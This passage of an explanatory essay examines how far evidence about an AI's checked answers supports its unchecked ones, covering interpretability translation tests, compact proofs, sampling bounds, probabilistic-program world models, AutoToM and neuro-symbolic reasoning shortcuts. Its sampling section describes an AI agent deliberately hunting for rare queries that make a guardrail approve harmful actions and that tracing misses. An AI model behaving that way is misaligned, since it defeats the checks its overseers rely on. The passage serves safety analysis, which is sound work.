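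If both answers depend on this estimate, the answer about the parcel should rise from 62% to 88%, and the answer about the seller should fall from 31% to 3%. If only one answer changes, the two don't share this step. The test doesn't require finding out whether either man is a cheat, so it can't show whether 31% is correct.

### Too many explanations

This test is only as reliable as the method researchers use to match activations to the steps of an algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, that several algorithms could fit the same network, and that one algorithm could fit different parts of it. So researchers might find two circuits for the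 seller that meet their criteria equally well, only one of which overlaps with the circuit for the parcel.

Translation can also introduce steps that a system never takes. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the shapes puzzle that checks whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer from all four shapes. No part of it compares the second pair, but we can deduce whether that pair matches from the final answer and the result for the first pair. If we label this deduction as a variable, we get the circuit that compares each pair. Every change to this new circuit corresponds to some change to the original, though sometimes a complicated one. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we should therefore say that the original circuit uses the algorithm that compares each pair.

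The same thing could happen with the seller. Suppose a network has learned from delivery records that 62% of silent sellers' parcels arrive, but has never estimated whether anyone is a cheat. Honest sellers' parcels arrive 90% of the time and cheats' parcels never do, so a translation can calculate from the network's answer that the chance a silent seller is a cheat is 1 − 0.62/0.9 = 31%. It would be wrong to call this the network's estimate, because the inference happened in the translation.

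*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there is no limit on how complicated the translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it. The proof assumes that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and could lead to any of the possible outputs, along with two milder conditions. A complicated enough translation can then identify the input from the activations, look up the algorithm's intermediate value for that input, and select activations that produce the required output.

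Their experiments produced such translations for real language models. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task. But when the translation was a small neural network, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size, which can't have been using it because their weights were random.

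On a numerical version of the shapes puzzle, the most complex translation scored over 80% on an untrained network. But one of the three algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried on this puzzle never scored much above 50%. They suspect the translation wasn't powerful enough in that case.

An explanation may also describe a network well on familiar inputs and badly on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and then made simplified versions of them. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of data than on new kinds. Sometimes the original handled the new data correctly and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better. An explanation that fits a thousand answers about parcels may therefore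 be wrong about how the network answers the question about the seller.

### Making the test harder to pass

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a network uses an algorithm depends on which translations we allow. They don't settle which ones we should allow, but think the choice should depend on what people want from computational explanations. One option is to allow only simple translations. A rotation was enough for the shapes puzzle, and most work on language models uses only linear translations, which add up activations with fixed weights. In Sutter and colleagues' tests on the largest Pythia model, the linear translation scored close to perfect only after full training, and its score roughly followed the model's own performance.

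Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence sometimes store symbols in a way that no linear translation can recover, although as of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large language model. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the translation may have been performing part of the task. They see no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow.

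For the shared-mechanism argument, a translation that is too simple is better than one that is too flexible. The simple one may lead people to discard an answer that came from the usual computation, but the flexible one may lead them to trust an answer about the seller because of a thousand results that never tested the computation behind it.

Researchers can also catch a translation that does the computation itself by testing it on material it wasn't fitted on. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a translation on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored badly. Researchers could fit a translation on questions about parcels, freeze it, and then test swaps on questions about sellers' intentions. The algorithm predicts how each answer should change, so they could score these swaps without knowing any seller's intentions. They should also run the same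 test on an untrained network, and count the result only if the trained network does much better.

Having several explanations may matter less than it seems. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation could be good enough if it lets people predict and control what a network does. The choice between explanations doesn't matter here if both answers pass through the same steps in all of them. If that is true in only some of them, premise 1 remains unsettled.

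### Proofs about every input

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying all 17 million combinations. The researchers looked for shorter proofs that rely on how the network works, and tested 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees.

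This avoids much of the dispute about translations, because a wrong account of the mechanism leads to a weak guarantee or none, not a false one. But nobody can try every input to a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>470</sup> texts of 100 tokens.

Short proofs have a different problem: an explanation never accounts for a network exactly. Suppose the explanation leaves 1,000 errors of 0.1, each equally likely to be positive or negative. If the errors are independent, their total is typically about 3, but a proof that can't rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors as a main obstacle to short proofs.

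A proof also needs an exact statement of what it is to prove, and "what the seller intended" isn't exact in the way that "the largest of four numbers" is. Researchers might instead try to prove that a network's answers about parcels and sellers always fit together as the small world model requires. That would support premise 1 without showing that the model is right.

### What 300 traced answers can show

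Without a proof, researchers have to rely on samples. Suppose they pick 300 unchecked queries at random, trace every answer and find that none took a different route from the one they expected. If a share p of all unchecked queries takes another route, the chance of drawing none of them is

(1 − p)<sup>300</sup>

Suppose researchers trace 300 randomly chosen answers and all of them take the same route. If a share p of all answers took another route, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. So the 95% upper bound on the share that takes another route is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 traced answers, again with no exceptions.

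If tracing detects only 60% of departures, the chance of finding none is (1 − 0.6p)<sup>300</sup>, and the bound rises to about 1.7%. Researchers could estimate this detection rate by training networks to use a different computation on certain questions and measuring the share of those cases that tracing detects.

Both bounds assume that researchers can interpret every trace in the sample. Lindsey and colleagues succeeded on about a quarter of their attempts with Haiku. At that rate, researchers would need 1,200 attempts to get 300 readable traces, and the other 900 might be unreadable because the network did something unusual. In the worst case, all 900 of those queries, or 75% of the sample, took another route.

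Even with perfect tracing, the 1% bound is an average over the questions people usually ask. If questions about hidden intentions make up 0.5% of unchecked queries, the network could answer all of them using a different computation without exceeding the bound. A sample of 300 queries would include none of these questions 22% of the time. Researchers could draw a separate sample of 300 questions about intentions, but they can do this only for kinds of questions they have thought of.

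An AI agent trying to get a guardrail to approve a harmful action will choose its queries deliberately. If one query in a million triggers a faulty computation in the guardrail, ordinary users will hardly ever come across it, but an agent that finds it can use it every time. Adjusting for the 60% detection rate doesn't help, because the researchers measured that rate on departures they had planted, and the agent may find one that their tracing always misses. To cover such queries, people would need a proof or a search for exceptions at least as thorough as the agent's.

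### A ladder of evidence

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four ways of applying results from animals to people, and argues that extrapolation is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar. The same principle suggests this order for evidence about networks, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence that two answers share a computation | How they could still differ |
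|---|---|
| The same weights produce both | The network may use different parts for each |
| The same features are active for both | Active features may not affect the answers |
| Changing those features changes both answers as expected | Other steps may differ |
| An algorithm with a simple translation predicts the effects of swaps on checked queries | The explanation may fail on unchecked queries |
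| The same translation, frozen, also predicts the effects of swaps on unchecked queries, and fails on an untrained network | Queries outside the test may take another route |
| Random samples of each kind of unchecked query contain no departures, and researchers know how many departures their tracing misses | Rare or deliberately chosen queries may take another route |
| A proof covers every query of a given kind | They can't differ in what the proof covers, but both may be wrong |

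Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with opposites and synonyms in three languages provided the kind of evidence described in the third row. Gross and colleagues had proofs, but only for networks that pick the largest number from a short list.

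## Systems that separate the world model from the inference engine

Engineers can build a system that has to use a single procedure for all its answers, instead of trying to find out whether a network has learned one. A learned component, usually a language model, writes a world model that people can read. A separate inference engine then calculates every answer from the world model.

### From a question to a calculation

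The written world model is often a probabilistic program, an ordinary program in which some steps are random draws. A language model asked about the late parcel might write the small world model like this:

1. Make the seller a cheat with a probability of 10%.
2. Make him stop replying with a probability of 80% if he is a cheat and 20% if he is honest.
3. Make the parcel arrive with a probability of 0% if he is a cheat and 90% if he is honest.

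It would also translate the evidence into a condition (he has stopped replying) and the question into a query (is he a cheat, or does the parcel arrive?).

The simplest engine uses rejection sampling. It runs the program many times, discards the runs in which the seller keeps replying, and counts the outcomes in the rest. About 260 of 1,000 runs remain, matching the 260 silent sellers among the original 1,000.

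Each run specifies both what the seller intended and what happened to the parcel. The engine answers both questions by counting the same 260 runs, so the two answers share a computation.

### Checking the engine on any query

In a model this small, an auditor can also calculate the exact answers by listing every possibility. Four combinations are consistent with a silent seller.

| Cheat? | Parcel arrives? | Calculation | Probability |
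|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.080 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.162 |
| No | No | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.018 |

The probabilities add up to 0.26. Dividing the relevant rows by this total gives the same answers as before, 31% for a cheat and 62% for an arrival.

If the engine keeps 1,000 runs, either answer will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. If it reports a 35% chance that the seller is a cheat, the four-point gap from 31% is nearly three times the typical error, so the auditor should suspect a fault. With 100,000 runs, the typical error falls to 0.15 points, and a four-point fault would be obvious. The auditor can therefore measure inference error on the unchecked query without learning anything about the real seller.

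Listing every possibility soon becomes impractical, since 300 yes-or-no variables have about 10<sup>90</sup> combinations. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes knowledge compilation, which can shrink the sum over these combinations by exploiting repeated patterns in the rules. Exact calculation is still infeasible in the worst case.

For larger models, the auditor can compare the engine's answer with a much longer run. This is less conclusive, because two runs that both miss a rare but important possibility will agree. Rejection sampling also becomes very slow when the evidence is unlikely. If a model gives each of ten independent messages a probability of 10%, the engine keeps, on average, one run in 10 billion.

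### Programs written on demand

*From Word Models to World Models*, a 2023 paper by Lionel Wong and others, used language models to translate English into probabilistic programs. According to *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025), that work covered cases where the text stated everything the program needed. The 2025 system also has to supply missing background knowledge.

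The system uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B and WebPPL, a language for probabilistic programs. Llama first translates a story's observations and questions into code. It then describes the relevant background in English, lists which things depend on which, and turns all this into a complete program. At several stages it generates multiple candidates, scores them, and keeps the best. WebPPL then calculates the answers by rejection sampling.

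The stories were about invented athletes in tug-of-war, canoe racing and the biathlon. Each story came with eight questions. Six were about hidden qualities, such as an athlete's strength or effort in a particular match, and two were about who would win a future match. A single program answered all eight, so the questions about effort and those about results shared an inference engine and a world model.

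Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with those of human participants. In most cases, they were closer to people's answers than those Llama gave without a program, whether it replied immediately or reasoned step by step first. The advantage was largest when other participants had added unexpected details, such as an injury or an energy drink. Without a program, Llama tended to change its answers too much after surprising information, and sometimes switched from rating a runner as fast to rating them as slow after a single loss.

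The study doesn't show whether the answers were correct. The athletes were fictional, so there were no facts about their effort to check the answers against. Agreement with people doesn't establish that an answer is right, and a human simulator could do very well on this test.

Reading the programs turned up mistakes. For example, Llama sometimes wrote in English that a canoe's speed depends on the average speed of its rowers, then wrote a program that didn't take the average. It also struggled with injuries that affect only later matches until the researchers gave it code for handling the order of events. The only automatic test of a finished program was whether it ran and returned an answer, so a program with a false assumption could pass.

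### Inferring what somebody believes

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about people's beliefs and goals. It starts with a small model of how a person's observations, beliefs and goals lead to their actions. A language model, GPT-4o, generates a few possible values for each hidden variable and estimates how likely each value is, given the other variables. The system combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. It can then add variables or earlier events to the model if that makes the answer more certain.

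In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The system's initial model gave this a probability of 50% because it left out her action. The system then added her action and her goal to the model.

AutoToM averaged 80.9% accuracy across five sets of questions, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. The improvement on individual sets ranged from 4.5 to 31.5 percentage points. When the researchers specified the models by hand, the average was 82.7%, less than two points higher than when the system chose its own models.

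These tests can score answers about hidden beliefs against a known truth because each story's writer decided what the characters believed. They are more informative than a comparison with human opinion, but they are still tests on checked queries. Real sellers may hide their intentions in ways the story writers didn't think of.

AutoToM also shows that a separate engine guarantees little. GPT-4o supplies every probability, and the explicit part of the calculation only multiplies and adds them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. If GPT-4o misjudges how cheats behave, the error will pass through the arithmetic into the answer.

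The preference for certainty is a bigger worry. AutoToM scores a model by how certain its answer is, minus a small penalty for each hidden variable. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and zero for complete certainty. If the current model gives a 31% chance that the seller is a cheat, and adding a variable would lower this to 3%, the entropy would fall from 0.62 to 0.13. That drop is far larger than the penalty, so the system would choose the second model even if the true probability was 60%. This rule may work well for stories with definite answers, but it favours unwarranted confidence on questions that the evidence can't settle.

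### Numbers with separate sources

An explicit model can get some of its probabilities from sources other than a language model. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) gives the example of a security camera that records someone at a garden gate with a box at 22:04. The household wants to know whether the visitor is a courier or a burglar, but a camera can't see a person's goal. The proposed system would combine the local burglary rate from the police, the courier company's delivery hours, and the household's own list of orders. If somebody cancelled an order, one number would change, and anyone could see how much this affected the answer.

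This offers some support for trusting answers to unchecked queries, because people can check several of the numbers behind them. In the parcel example, they can measure how many sellers stop replying and how many late parcels arrive. But they can't measure how often cheats stop replying unless they know who the cheats are. The paper describes a vision and reports no tests of a working system. Soru acknowledges that exact calculation could be intractable, and that confidence figures from language models change with the wording of a question.

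*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and others, proposes adding a verifier to an explicit world model. People would specify which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier would have to prove that an AI system's actions meet the specification, or at least prove an upper limit on the probability that they won't. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop tools for this approach.

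A proof would cover checked and unchecked queries alike, but only relative to the world model, so it would not expose model error.

### How this differs from the Scientist AI

The Scientist AI proposal gives most of the engine's work to a neural network, the Predictor. In return, the system could consider far more theories than anyone could write into a program for a single question. The table compares what an auditor could recalculate in each design.

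| Design | Source of the probabilities | What combines them | What an auditor can recalculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | A program written by a language model | WebPPL | The whole answer, given the program |
| Zhang and colleagues | A language model's estimates | An explicit sum | The sum, given the estimates |
| Scientist AI, slow route | The Predictor's estimates | An explicit average | The average, given the estimates |
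| Scientist AI, fast route | Not written down | The Predictor | The answer only in very small worlds |

AutoToM is therefore closer to the Scientist AI's slow route than to the system that writes a full program. In both AutoToM and the slow route, a network provides numbers that nobody can recalculate, and ordinary code combines them.

### One engine, many world models

A shared engine doesn't ensure a shared world model. Wong and colleagues' system writes a new program for each story. If it also wrote a new one for each question, its program for the question about the parcel might be a single line that gives late parcels from silent sellers a 62% chance of arriving. A thousand deliveries would test that line thoroughly, but they wouldn't test the numbers needed for the question about the seller, such as the share of sellers who cheat.

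Designers could require the system to answer both questions from one fixed program. The record on parcels would then test at least some of the assumptions behind the answer about the seller. But a fixed program can't deal with details that nobody anticipated. Before seeing a story, nobody knows whether an injury, the weather or an energy drink will matter, so Wong and colleagues write new programs.

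The system can also write several programs for the same question and check whether their answers agree. In the sports study, the system wrote ten programs for each story, but they resembled each other and the examples in Llama's instructions too closely for agreement to be strong evidence that an answer was correct.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Many systems combine a neural network with fixed rules. The network turns raw data, such as a picture, into concepts, and the rules calculate an answer from those concepts. People often train such systems only on the final answers, because labelling the concepts is expensive. The network can then learn a reasoning shortcut, where it produces the wrong concepts but the final answers are still right.

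The simplest example uses exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network sees two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and people check only the exclusive-or. If the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, it still gets every exclusive-or right, so people can't detect the misreadings.

| Digits in the picture | Correct output | Network's reading | System's output |
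|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The system gets every question about a single digit wrong, even though the rule is correct, the engine applies it perfectly, and the training data can include every combination. It would answer 100% of checked queries correctly and 0% of unchecked ones. Premises 1 and 2 of the shared-mechanism argument would then be true and its conclusion false.

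*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) measured how often systems learn such shortcuts. In one experiment, the rule gave 1 if an odd number of the three input bits were 1. The researchers trained systems of three types until they had 30 of each type with nearly perfect outputs. All 90 had learned a shortcut. When the researchers made the network process each bit separately, none did.

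Processing two bits separately doesn't help if the network reads both in the same way. Flipping both doesn't change whether the number of 1s is odd, so the checked answers don't expose the mistake. With three bits they do, because flipping all three changes whether the number of 1s is odd.

Another experiment used sums of two handwritten digits, but the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Each pair had either two even digits or two odd digits, so a network could swap even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right. On F1, a score out of 100 that counts both missed cases and false alarms, one type of system got 99.3 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits.

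Shortcuts can also be dangerous. In a driving task, a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, so a network can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop correctly. If engineers put that network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive at pedestrians. On real driving scenes, a system trained only on the correct actions scored 71.4 on actions but 39.4 on its 21 concepts.

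The language models in the sports study and AutoToM were less exposed to this problem because nobody had trained them only on final answers. But if engineers trained a language model to write programs that predict deliveries well, a variable called "cheat" could come to mean anything that improves the predictions. A system that learns the rules as well as the concepts can go wrong in even more ways. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) calls the resulting mistakes joint reasoning shortcuts.

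### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. For exclusive-or, one labelled digit is enough, because only two readings fit the checked answers and the label rules one of them out. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) applies this idea more widely, with one labelled example of each concept.

More complicated tasks may need many more labels. When the researchers added concept labels to the driving task, the concept score rose from 39.4 to 60.5, but the action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Some of the labels were poor, and even a network trained only on concept labels scored just 60.3 on concepts. In the worst case, according to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, people would have to label every combination of concepts to rule out all shortcuts.

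Other remedies don't require labels for the hidden concepts. Nobody has such labels for real sellers' intentions. The table shows how these remedies would work for exclusive-or if one network reads both digits.

| Remedy | Does it expose the flipped reading? | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Also check the sum of the digits | Yes, because flipping 0, 0 changes the sum from 0 to 2 | People need another checkable quantity that depends on the same concepts |
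| Require the network to reconstruct the picture from its concepts | No, because the flipped digits contain the same information | It needs an extra network and is difficult for complex scenes |
| Encourage the network to use all concepts equally often | No, if 0s and 1s are equally common | It is cheap but comes with no guarantee |
| Spread the probability over all readings that fit | No, but the system admits that it doesn't know | It can require several networks |

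Checking another quantity can be very effective. In an experiment with a few pairs of digits, one type of system scored close to 0 on the digits when trained on their sums, 76.1 when trained on their products, and 99.8 when trained on both. In the case of sellers, this is a reason to predict and check many things that depend on their intentions, such as whether they buy postage. But adding checks doesn't help if they all depend on intentions in the same ambiguous way. Similarly, *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) found that background knowledge about concepts helped only when it resolved an ambiguity that the checked answers left.

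When no remedy can tell two readings apart, the system should report the ambiguity. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that the system should give all such readings equal probability. For example, if the picture shows a 1 and a 0, the system should assign 50% probability to "1, 0" and 50% to "0, 1".

Many systems can't express this answer because they save time by treating the two digits as independent. If such a system gives each digit a 50% chance of being a 1, it also gives a 25% chance that both are, although the exclusive-or rules this out. A method called bears trains a group of networks to find different readings and averages their answers. Five to ten networks are usually enough, according to the survey, but training that many multiplies the computation needed.

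Bengio wants this kind of caution from a Scientist AI. A single network that had learned the flipped reading would instead give a wrong answer with complete confidence.

### Finding the ambiguity in advance

If the rules are written down, a computer can look for shortcuts before anyone trains a network. The program in Takemura, Inoue and Nishino's *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) looks for every way of matching a network's outputs to concepts that satisfies the rules. If only the intended matching satisfies them, there are no shortcuts of this kind.

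For exclusive-or, the program found exactly one unintended match, which the researchers removed by adding one constraint. For each of two driving tasks, it stopped counting at 10,000. One of these tasks needed 21 extra constraints, as many as the network had outputs, and none of the repair methods worked on the other. The driving counts may be too high, because the researchers used only a few invented examples per task and real training data could rule out more matches.

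Each search took about half a second, although the time can grow exponentially in the worst case. The search needs a statement of the intended match but no labelled pictures. It can therefore test part of premise 3 by showing whether right answers to the checked queries would guarantee that the hidden concepts are right too. Nobody can run this search on a network whose rules aren't written down, and Takemura and colleagues exclude such networks from their results.

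### Whether people can audit a large model

Explicit systems are slow as well as narrow. Wong and colleagues halved the number of samples in their most complicated experiment because rejection sampling took so long, and AutoToM calls a language model many times for each question. Faster inference engines would help with the calculation but not with interpreting the text.

Suppose an auditor needs a minute to judge each assumption in a world model. A fixed model with 10,000 assumptions would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks, which is reasonable for something people will use for years. But if a guardrail wrote a new 50-line program for each of an AI agent's 1,000 daily actions, checking them all at a minute per line would take more than 100 full-time auditors. The auditors could check a random sample, but an agent could still seek out the faulty programs.

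Auditors also can't tell whether a number is right just by reading it, and may have no idea whether 80% of cheats stop replying. But they can change an assumption, run the engine again and see how much the answer changes.

For example, the small world model assumes that cheats' parcels never arrive. An auditor could raise their arrival rate above zero, keep honest sellers' rate at 90%, and adjust the share of cheats so that the model still predicts that 62% of silent sellers' parcels arrive.

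| Cheats' parcels that arrive | Silent sellers' parcels that arrive (checked) | Chance that a silent seller is a cheat (unchecked) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 31% |
| 20% | 62% | 40% |
| 40% | 62% | 55% |
| 60% | 62% | 92% |

A perfect record on deliveries fits every row equally well. The auditor would learn that the answer about the seller depends almost entirely on how often cheats give in and send the goods, and could report a range instead of 31%. With a neural network, it would be much harder to change this one assumption without changing anything else.

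This kind of audit depends on somebody questioning the right assumption. "Cheats' parcels never arrive" is easy to question because it is a line in the program. Something the program leaves out is harder to notice, such as the possibility that five complaints about a seller came from the same person.
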